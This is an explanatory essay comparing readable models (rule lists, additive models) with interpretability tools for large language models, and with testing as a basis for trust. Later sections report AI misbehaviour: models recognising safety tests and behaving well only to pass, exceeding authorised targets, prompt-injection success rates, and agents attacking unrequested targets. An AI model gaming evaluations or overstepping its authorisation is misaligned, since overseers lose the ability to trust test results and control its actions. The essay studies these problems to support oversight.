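g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

The *x*s are the inputs and *y* is the outcome. If *y* is 1 for yes and 0 for no, its expected value E[*y*] is the probability of a yes. The function g converts that probability to a scale on which effects can be added, usually the logarithm of the odds. β₀ is a baseline, and each *f* is a curve that shows how much one input raises or lowers the total. The curves can bend, so the risk of rearrest can fall with age and then level off. Readers can look at each curve separately. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, which readers can view as heat maps.

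Good short models are hard to find. For rule lists and decision trees, Rudin has the computer minimise this sum:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

Size is the number of rules or branches, and λ is the penalty for each one. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Older programs added one condition at a time without searching for the best combination, and Rudin writes that they might use 200 conditions when five would be enough.

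### Three rules against COMPAS

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present a program called CORELS that solves this problem for rule lists. CORELS discards the beginning of a list as soon as it can show that no continuation would beat the best list found so far. When nothing is left to try, it has proved that no better list exists for that training data, that λ and that stock of possible conditions. They used the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who received COMPAS scores in 2013 and 2014. To predict who would face a new charge within two years, CORELS found this list:

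1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

A 19-year-old man with a clean record gets a yes, while a 19-year-old woman with a clean record and a 30-year-old with three prior offences both get a no.

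In ten rounds of testing on people left out of the training data, lists like this one were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. The result is a tie, because each test group had about 690 people and chance alone would typically move either figure by nearly two points. Neither model is impressive, since about 46% of these people faced a new charge and predicting "no" for everybody would have been right 54% of the time.

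The tie between COMPAS and the rule lists is also weaker evidence against complexity than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. The comparison does show that courts gained no accuracy by using a secret model. Angelino and colleagues provide better evidence about complexity. They also tried several standard learning methods on the same data, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and none did significantly better than the rule lists.

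Short models have practical advantages too. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one mistake in their file. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who had the three rules in front of her could see at once whether they took the charge's seriousness into account.

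### Why a good simple model often exists

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give conflicting accounts of one crime. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set as all the models in a chosen class whose training error is within a small margin θ of the lowest. If the best model is wrong on 34% of training cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 35%.

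If this set is large, a simple model is probably in it. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why it is often large:

1. Many outcomes depend partly on chance, which statisticians call noise. Two men leave prison with identical records, one finds a job, and only the other is arrested again. No model that sees only their records can get both right.
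2. Noise makes results on the training data less reliable. A complicated model can fit the accidents in that data, and it then does worse on new cases.
3. Analysts discover this when they test on cases they held back, so they move to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models come close to the best one.

For the last step, suppose that every complicated model has a simple one within some small distance δ. If twenty separate balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set, the model at the centre of each ball has a simple neighbour in that ball. The set therefore contains at least twenty simple models that are nearly as accurate as the best.

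Semenova and colleagues prove parts of this for particular kinds of noise and for decision trees, and they check the fourth step on 19 datasets. The argument still shows only what is likely, so a bank can't assume that a readable model exists for its own loans. There is direct evidence in lending, though. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build a black box and then explain it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven methods on the competition data. Their accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%, and the most accurate was a readable additive model. A decision tree with seven endings reached about 72%.

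The argument requires noisy outcomes and simple models that can closely approximate complicated ones. In practice it also requires input columns that are meaningful on their own, such as age or number of arrests, and a modern program to search for the simple models. The argument is harder to make for images and text. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that there is no randomness in whether a given picture contains a chair, so noise doesn't limit how accurate a complicated model can be. No one could write a short rule about individual pixels that identifies chairs, either. She accepts that large neural networks dominate for both images and text.

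For images, Rudin suggests constraining the network itself. One such network identifies a bird by comparing its head, throat and feathers with parts of the training photographs and adding up the similarities. It is about as accurate as the ordinary network it came from. It is only partly readable, since a viewer learns that the throat resembles a sparrow's throat but not why the network treated the two as similar. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to build similar constraints into language models.

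### What doctors found in a pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), neural networks made the best predictions, but another method, which produced readable rules, learned the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

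The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to treat at home would have sent away people who needed intensive care to survive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthmatics, but decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women also got extra care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers used logistic regression instead, a weighted sum in which anyone could reverse the weight on asthma by hand.

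Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with some pairwise terms on data from 14,199 of these patients. The model showed the asthma pattern again, and it also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower risk, which the original project had missed. An expert can delete or redraw the model's curve for any of these factors.

For example, the age curve subtracts 0.27 from the total for patients under 50 and adds 0.35 at age 86. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. If everything else contributes nothing, a 45-year-old has a total of −2.47, or a risk of about 8%, and an 86-year-old has −1.85, or about 14%.

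The additive model was also accurate. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02.

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unrepaired model is correct for an insurer, who wants to know how patients fare under the usual care. It is dangerous only for deciding on treatment. The asthma pattern would have improved the model's score in a test on more patients from the same hospitals, so finding the danger required someone to read the model and know some medicine. Doctors noticed this pattern because it was absurd, and they might well have accepted a harmful one that looked sensible. *An Evaluation of the Doctor Interpretability of GA2Ms*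 objects that nobody had tested whether doctors understand this type of additive model correctly.

### Readable models can still be unjust

The three-rule list predicts that a 19-year-old man will commit a crime on the basis of his age and sex alone. It also wrongly predicts new charges for black defendants more often than for white ones, as COMPAS does. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this is because black defendants in the county's records were younger and had more prior crimes, an average of 4.4 against 2.6. Nobody can tell from the list how much of that difference comes from policing. Angelino and colleagues argue that people can debate the list's fairness much more easily when they can see it, though they don't claim that it is fair. That is a reasonable defence, but it depends on people actually having the debate.

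Simplicity may even create unfairness. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) use a formal model in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* to argue that simplicity turns disadvantage into bias against the disadvantaged group. The mortgage tree roughly illustrates how this could happen. If the bank shortens the tree by dropping the question about savings, it rejects everyone who has ever lived in a listed postcode, including Applicant E, whose savings had qualified her for the loan.

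Rudin and colleagues accept that simplifying an existing model usually makes it less accurate, but they deny that accuracy is lost when analysts fit a simple model directly to noisy outcomes. Programs can now list all the good small trees for a dataset, so the bank can pick the fairest, and an outsider can check its claim that no fairer one exists. This is a good answer as long as there are enough people at risk to affect the measure of fairness. If applicants like E make up 1% of all applicants, two models whose accuracy differs by one percentage point can treat all of them in opposite ways.

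Having many good models also makes individual decisions look arbitrary. In seven of its ten rounds, CORELS produced a list that predicts "no" for a 24-year-old with two prior offences, and in the other three it produced one that predicts "yes". Rudin regards this instability as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. The 24-year-old may disagree, but he can at least see the choice and ask someone to defend it. However, publishing all the candidates puts privacy at risk. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, show that a single short model reveals little about the people in its training data, but each additional model helps an attacker reconstruct their records.

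### Long models and a proposed rule

Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody could read all of those terms, so the researchers show the six that add most to a given patient's risk. Rudin defends long sets of rules in a similar way. A bank that rejects anybody who meets any one of several hundred conditions can show a rejected applicant the one she met, which is a true and sufficient reason. An auditor who wants to know whether any of the conditions stands in for race needs more than that, but he can at least search for every line that mentions an address, which he couldn't do with a network's weights.

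A bank that prefers to keep its black box could try to measure how much of the model's behavior its explanations miss. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, rebuild a model's predictions by adding up the effects that an explanation assigns to each input, then check how closely the result matches the model on new cases. They compared four common explanation methods on 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic ones. The best method depended entirely on whether the inputs were related, as income and savings usually are, so the bank would have to study its data before choosing one. Selbæk and Hammer also found that some popular quality measures score a deliberately damaged explanation above an intact one, which would make it hard for a bank to prove that its explanations are good.

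Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Rudin and colleagues would make readable models the default for many such decisions, with exceptions where a model is always right, where nobody needs a reason, or where there is no practical way to build a readable one. Under any of these rules, someone other than the seller would have to do some of the searching for readable models, because a company that charges for each prediction has little reason to look hard for three rules that any court could copy for free.

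## The case for building powerful models and learning to look inside them

Rudin accepts that large neural networks dominate for text and images. Companies build these networks because they work, and few would give up a language model just because no readable one exists. Some researchers therefore accept opaque models and work on tools for inspecting them.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that nobody can stop AI from advancing, but people can influence the order in which advances arrive. He wants good tools for looking inside models before those models become overwhelmingly powerful.

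### Amodei's race and its 2027 target

Amodei mainly worries that training could produce a model that deceives people or seeks power without anyone intending it. He compares trying to find out by talking to the model to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, which may teach you something but is unreliable. He also thinks opacity keeps the argument about these dangers from being settled, since nobody can catch a model in the middle of a deceitful plan. Being able to inspect models would have more ordinary benefits too, such as letting lenders use them for mortgage assessments where the law requires an explanation.

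Dario Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of faults in a model, and he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. But he also thinks AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, the scan might arrive three to nine years after the first models that most need it. Anthropic has a nearer goal, which is that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

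To gain time, Amodei supported export controls on chips to China, because democracies with a lead of a year or two could use some of it to work on interpretability. He opposed a legal duty to scan models, since it wasn't clear what such a law should require, but he supported requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. He also warned developers against training a model on the results of its scans, because a clean scan would then no longer show whether the training had removed a fault or only the signs of it.

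The target is now a few weeks or about a year away, depending on how one reads "by 2027". In an interview recorded in January 2026, Amodei still called internal inspection the only reliable route to safe AI, according to a summary by the Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026). In 2025 he had doubted that any slowdown was possible, even among companies in democratic countries, but in September 2026 he published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, calls the essay a real reversal. She reports that he changed his mind because AI systems now help to build their successors and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack.

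Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to concentrate on fully understanding neural networks, but over the past year has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This doesn't contradict the 2027 target, which is about detecting problems and doesn't require full understanding. But if Ball's title is right that Amodei wants two more years, Amodei can hardly think the scanner is nearly ready.

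### Finding features in a mixture

Early researchers hoped to interpret a network one unit at a time, and in image models this sometimes worked. Amodei describes a unit that detected cars partly by using other units that detected wheels below the car. In language models, however, most units responded to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own pattern across many units.

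Two units are enough to show the problem. Suppose a network uses them for three concepts, each with a pattern, or direction:

- Dallas: (1, 0)
- rabbits: (0, 1)
- hedging, as in "perhaps" or "it seems": (0.6, 0.8)

The first unit is active for both Dallas and hedging, so an inspector who looks only at that unit can't tell which of them the text is about. Sparse dictionary methods look at all the units together. They write an activation *h*, the list of numbers the units produce at one point in the text, as a weighted sum of a few directions *d*. The most common tool for this, a sparse autoencoder, learns the directions and a way of choosing the weights *f* from a very large number of activations. In its basic form, training tries to make this quantity small:

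loss = ‖*h* − (*f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ)‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first part is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the activation and the weighted sum. The second part is a penalty on the total weight, which pushes most of the weights to zero, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. Weights can't be negative. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the program could lower the penalty by using long directions with tiny weights.

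Suppose the activation is (1.25, 1.6) and λ is 0.2. Here are three ways to describe it:

| Description | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 × Dallas + 1.6 × rabbits | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 × hedging + 0.05 × Dallas | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 × hedging | 0.0025 | 0.40 | 0.4025 |

Of these three descriptions, the last has the lowest loss, so the method would select it and list only hedging. That description leaves out a trace of Dallas, which may be noise or a faint but real part of the network's computation.

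The program's directions, usually called features, come without labels, so someone has to look at the passages where a feature is strongest and label it. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and used an AI system to label them. Reading those labels at one per second would take a person nearly a year without sleep. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

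For each word of a text, an inspector gets a short list of labels, each with a strength and the passages it was based on. She should check how much of the activation the list leaves out and whether each label still fits on other texts. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, cite researchers who thought they had found what one unit in the language model BERT responded to. The pattern vanished on a different dataset, and the same could happen with a feature.

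Even a well-labelled feature may play no part in the behaviour a researcher is studying. She can test whether it does by strengthening or weakening the feature and watching how the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a more careful test. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the errors to features for harm and refusal, which together reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Weakening a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the wrong answers. However, Anthropic describes the work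 as preliminary, and the label "refusal" could still be too broad or too narrow.

### Tracing a route from question to answer

A list of features doesn't tell an inspector how the model got from one to the next. Circuit tracing tries to fill that in. Fortune (2025) compared Anthropic's version to the fMRI scans that neuroscientists use on human brains, but a brain scan mostly shows where activity occurs, and circuit tracing is after the steps. A network's units come in layers, each feeding the next, and in outline the method goes like this:

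1. Run the model on one prompt and record which features are active in each layer.
2. Estimate how much each earlier feature added to each later one. If a feature has strength 3 and its connection to a later feature has weight 0.5, it added 1.5.
3. Drop the weak links, group similar features, and draw the rest as a diagram that runs from the words of the prompt to the answer.

Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In the diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". An inspector can see that the model worked out the state first, rather than relying on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

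The diagram is a hypothesis, and she can test it by changing a step in the middle. If she weakens "Texas" and strengthens "California", the answer should change to Sacramento. If it stays Austin, the diagram may be wrong, or the network may have compensated for the change, as networks often do. Researchers call this self-repair, and it means a step can matter in normal use even though removing it changes nothing. The diagram also covers only one prompt, and the model may answer a slightly different question through different steps. When Amodei wrote, researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

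### Models that describe activations in words

Feature lists and diagrams take training to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary prose. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the method needs some way to score the attempts.

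Their solution uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z*. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. It's a bit like describing a painting over the phone to someone who has to paint it. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average error:

loss = average of ‖*h* − reconstructor(*z*)‖²

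The researchers convert this into a score that is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it is perfect. Their finished systems score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions miss 20% to 40% of the variation.

The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English, so the two copies could in principle end up using a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train both on ordinary summaries of text, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style.

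In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model started the second line, the description of its activation at the end of the first already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with the new rhyme. This suggests that the rabbit in the description was connected to what the model was about to write.

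The same description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Anyone can catch this by checking the prompt, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch because there is no original to compare it with. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, advises reading for recurring themes and looking for independent evidence before trusting a finding.

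For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English, and the descriptions suggested it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. One such message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. The descriptions eventually led them to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in another language. The researchers could read these examples directly, so they no longer had to take the descriptions on trust.

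It is harder to check whether a model has registered that it is being tested, because no one can look up what the model believed. Anthropic's descriptions show signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. When the researchers rewrote test cases to be more realistic, the signs became less common, as they should if the descriptions reflect something real.

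Researchers train activation oracles, a related tool, on questions about activations for which they already know the answers. In an August 2026 experiment reported by MINT Research, Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues built oracles from models that had been given an obsession with either Italian food or military submarines. The submarine oracle detected the Italian-food obsession with an accuracy of about 0.57, but the submarine obsession with an accuracy of only about 0.03. An oracle built from a model with neither obsession scored roughly 0.65 on Italian food and 0.7 on submarines.

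Fornasiere and colleagues think this happens because training rewards an oracle for describing what varies from prompt to prompt. If an obsession is present in every activation the oracle trains on, the oracle learns to leave it out. An inspector therefore needs to know which model her oracle was built from. If a fault arose early in training, there may be no version of the model without it from which to build an oracle.

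### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, used to try to work out a network's complete mechanism. The team gave this up in favour of narrower work that it can test on current models. Nanda explained why in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the team's reasons.

Some interpretability results have been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders still leave a substantial error that "shows no signs of going away", and self-repair, in which parts of a model compensate for a part that has been disabled, makes experiments harder to interpret. Most existing methods also struggle with long tasks in which a model uses tools and writes thousands of words of reasoning.

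The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and also came to think it had judged them by the wrong measure, which was how well they reconstructed activations with few features. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody could say how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that detectors built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders did prove useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

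The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic. On existing safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, which was suspiciously good. The model was recognising the tests and behaving well in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that corresponded to noticing a test. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. This showed that the 0% result was wrong, even though the researchers understood little of what was going on inside the model. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better than this simple method.

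So the team now begins with a practical task, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. It tries simple methods first, including reading the model's written reasoning, and builds new tools only when those fail. It still regards complete understanding as one bet among several, but it wants people to judge that bet by practical results too. Lindsey gives similar reasons for the later change at Anthropic, but he also worries that capable models increasingly work things out without writing them down, which makes tools that read activations more urgent.

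Not everyone likes the change. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, and that researchers who demand results within ten years will miss discoveries of that kind. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on practical tasks, the work that scores well survives, whether or not anybody learned how the model works. On this view, natural language autoencoders fail because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given statement, and because the statement may be invented.

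These are fair objections to giving up basic research everywhere, but they are weaker as advice to an inspector who has to decide this month whether a company can release a model. For that decision, she can use the 8% result but not a theory that may be ready in 2035.

### Whether anyone could follow the explanation

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone could ever fully explain a large language model in a form people can use. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. A large language model is also a complex system, with huge numbers of weak connections, so they expect that trying to explain it component by component will fail too.

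Their strongest argument is about size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. A terabyte is a billion kilobytes. If a paragraph captured everything the model does, it could replace the model, as in Rudin's point about added explanations. A summary can keep the main patterns, but it will lose the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The sparse autoencoder's loss of the trace of Dallas is a small example.

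They also point to the field's record. DeepMind researchers once spent months analysing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, and the units they identified explained less when the task's format changed slightly. In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". That is too harsh now, because the Russian replies and the hidden 8% are returns, though modest ones.

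Some interpretability researchers still dispute the premise. According to a Newsroom America notice, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in a 2026 post that neural networks may be more legible than people thought, and the post drew both praise and scepticism. Nanda instead accepts an incomplete understanding. Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarises the hope as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other safety methods to fill the gaps.

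More importantly, an inspector rarely needs to compress the whole model. She wants to answer a specific question, such as why it replied in Russian to a particular message or whether it detected that it was being tested. A true answer can fit in a paragraph, even if the model is very large.

The two sides are also closer in practice than the title of Hendrycks and Hiscott's article suggests. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, a way of looking inside models that finds and adjusts patterns of activity spread across many units without first working out the mechanism in detail. Subtracting a direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much the same kind of work, and DeepMind's team presents it as an example for interpretability research to follow.

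Rare cases remain a serious problem for Amodei's scan. An inspector who has to certify that a model contains no dangerous tendency can't start from a strange reply, which would show her where to look. Even on Nanda's optimistic figures, she would find 90% of the concepts 90% of the time, or 81% overall, and miss about one in five. The missed concepts may not be harmless, and if a model has learned to hide something, an inspector would expect it to be among them.

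## The case that testing is enough

An inspector can learn how often a model will give a wrong answer by testing it on many cases and counting the mistakes. She wouldn't learn this from finding four-fifths of the model's concepts. Some philosophers think that test results should usually determine whether people may rely on a system, and that the demand to see inside it is often a hindrance.

### Aspirin, lithium and the radical mastectomy

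The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medical AI in a 2019 essay. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and London writes that the reason it works is still uncertain. *"Just" accuracy?*, a reply to London, quotes him as saying that opaque decisions of this kind "are commonplace in medicine".

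Plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of cancer implied that removing as much breast tissue as possible would reduce the risk of recurrence. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because more people taking it were getting cancer and dying than in the control group.

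London would therefore have regulators treat an AI system much like a drug. They would approve it for a specific task after testing it on data from varied settings and comparing it with current care in a trial, and they would keep reviewing its performance. If a black box detects more cancers than a readable model, a hospital that chooses the readable one will miss cancers that the black box would have found. London calls it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer simpler models across the board without firm evidence that their benefits make up for such losses.

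London, like Caruana, accepts that the pneumonia model was right about patients who received the usual care. He thinks the mistake would have been using it to decide whom to treat at home, when nobody had validated it for that purpose.

But validating the model for that decision would have been hard. Only a trial that let it send asthmatics home would have exposed the fault, and some of those patients might have died. The doctors who read the rule found the fault without putting anyone at risk.

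Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2024), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reverse London's phrase by suggesting that preferring accurate black boxes to less accurate but readable systems may itself be a lethal prejudice. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, worries that opacity makes it harder to ensure that a model will work outside the setting where it was tested, and harder for doctors to make good decisions with it. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, want interpretability alongside trials, partly because legal precedents on negligence no longer work if a machine's recommendation counts the same as a human instruction. These are reasons to want more than trials, but London could answer some of them with further trials, such as one at each new hospital.

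### Going straight for the goal

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people who complain about black boxes usually want something other than interpretability, such as a justification for a decision or an assurance that it wasn't discriminatory. If they treat interpretation as the goal, they overlook other ways to get what they want. She also distinguishes the cause of an output from the reasons for it. In a passage quoted in Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper, she compares a causal account of a network's answer to a person explaining an opinion by describing how their neurons are firing.

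Her argument works quite well for the mortgage lawsuit. The panel that rated ten applicants as equally qualified found the unequal treatment without looking inside the algorithm. A court could order the bank to retrain its model until equally qualified black and white applicants got loans at the same rate, and then test the result on new applications. Nobody would have to find the question about addresses. If the model were a large network, retraining and testing it would probably be quicker than tracing a proxy for race through its weights.

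The court would still have to decide who counts as equally qualified, and Applicant B still wouldn't know why the bank refused her. Krishnan herself says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

### The bitter lesson

The history of AI seems to support judging systems by results. Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research, in *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods that can use ever more computing, above all search and learning, have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, massive search beat methods based on how people understand the game in 1997, and the same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

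This lesson about building capable systems implies that a company that insists on a design people find natural will probably fall behind in the long run, at least on tasks like these. But people may still be able to inspect the winning system, and may still need to. Deep Blue, for example, won by search, and its programmers still knew its aim.

Sutton comes closest to discussing inspection when he calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. That supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts about summarising a whole network, though an inspector with a narrow question doesn't need such a summary. All four of Sutton's examples also have a clear measure of success, such as who won a chess match. Lending decisions are harder to judge, because nobody sees whether a rejected borrower would have repaid.

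### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a system fails at a fixed rate *p*, and a tester gives it *n* independent tests drawn from the same mixture of cases it will meet in use. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) for small *p*. That chance drops to 5% when *np* = −ln 0.05, or about 3. A system with a failure rate above about 3/*n* therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing every test, so if the system does pass them all, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

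Whether that is good enough depends on deployment scale. The table assumes a billion uses a day.

| Failure rate | Failures per day | Clean tests needed to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 18,000 | about 56,000 | 54,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 3 billion |

The second row corresponds to a simulation described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which used more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a run with no flags could not have ruled out about 56,000 failures a day at a billion uses a day.

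Running three million tests is practical if they are short and a program can mark them. A service with a billion daily uses handles that many in about four minutes. But a single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs 4.7 million tests to exclude the same rate. If the marking program misses half of all failures, she needs twice as many tests. Showing that a harm happens less than once a year would take about a trillion tests without a failure, or three years of the service's traffic.

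A percentage is hard to interpret without the number of tests behind it. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target, and reports that Sol did this 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. That is a large improvement, but 0% from 100 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of 3%, and 0% from 1,000 attempts with a true rate of 0.3%.

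The bound also applies only to the average failure rate across all applicants. If applicants like E, whose savings should get them a loan despite their old address, make up 1% of all applicants, then 3,000 tests will include about 30 of them. Passing every test shows that the overall failure rate is below one in 1,000, but the rate for people like E could still be as high as one in ten.

Attackers also do not behave like a random sample of users. According to the system card, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to redirect it with malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who kept trying would have an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 330 tries.

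### Models that can tell a test from real use

Unlike aspirin, which works the same way in a trial as it does at home, a language model can respond to signs that it is being tested. If it does, passing the test may be weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents. The scores are AUCs, which here measure the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that the best model in Needham's study did worse than a simple human baseline.

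Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise with newer models and better controls. They used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would cause anyone concrete harm. If four out of five replies pointed to a test, the transcript scored 0.8. The twelve models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models.

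There are reasons not to take these numbers too literally. Every model tested for this effect rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and the writer's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's actual traffic. The models were also answering a direct question, so Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. They didn't measure whether models act on what they notice.

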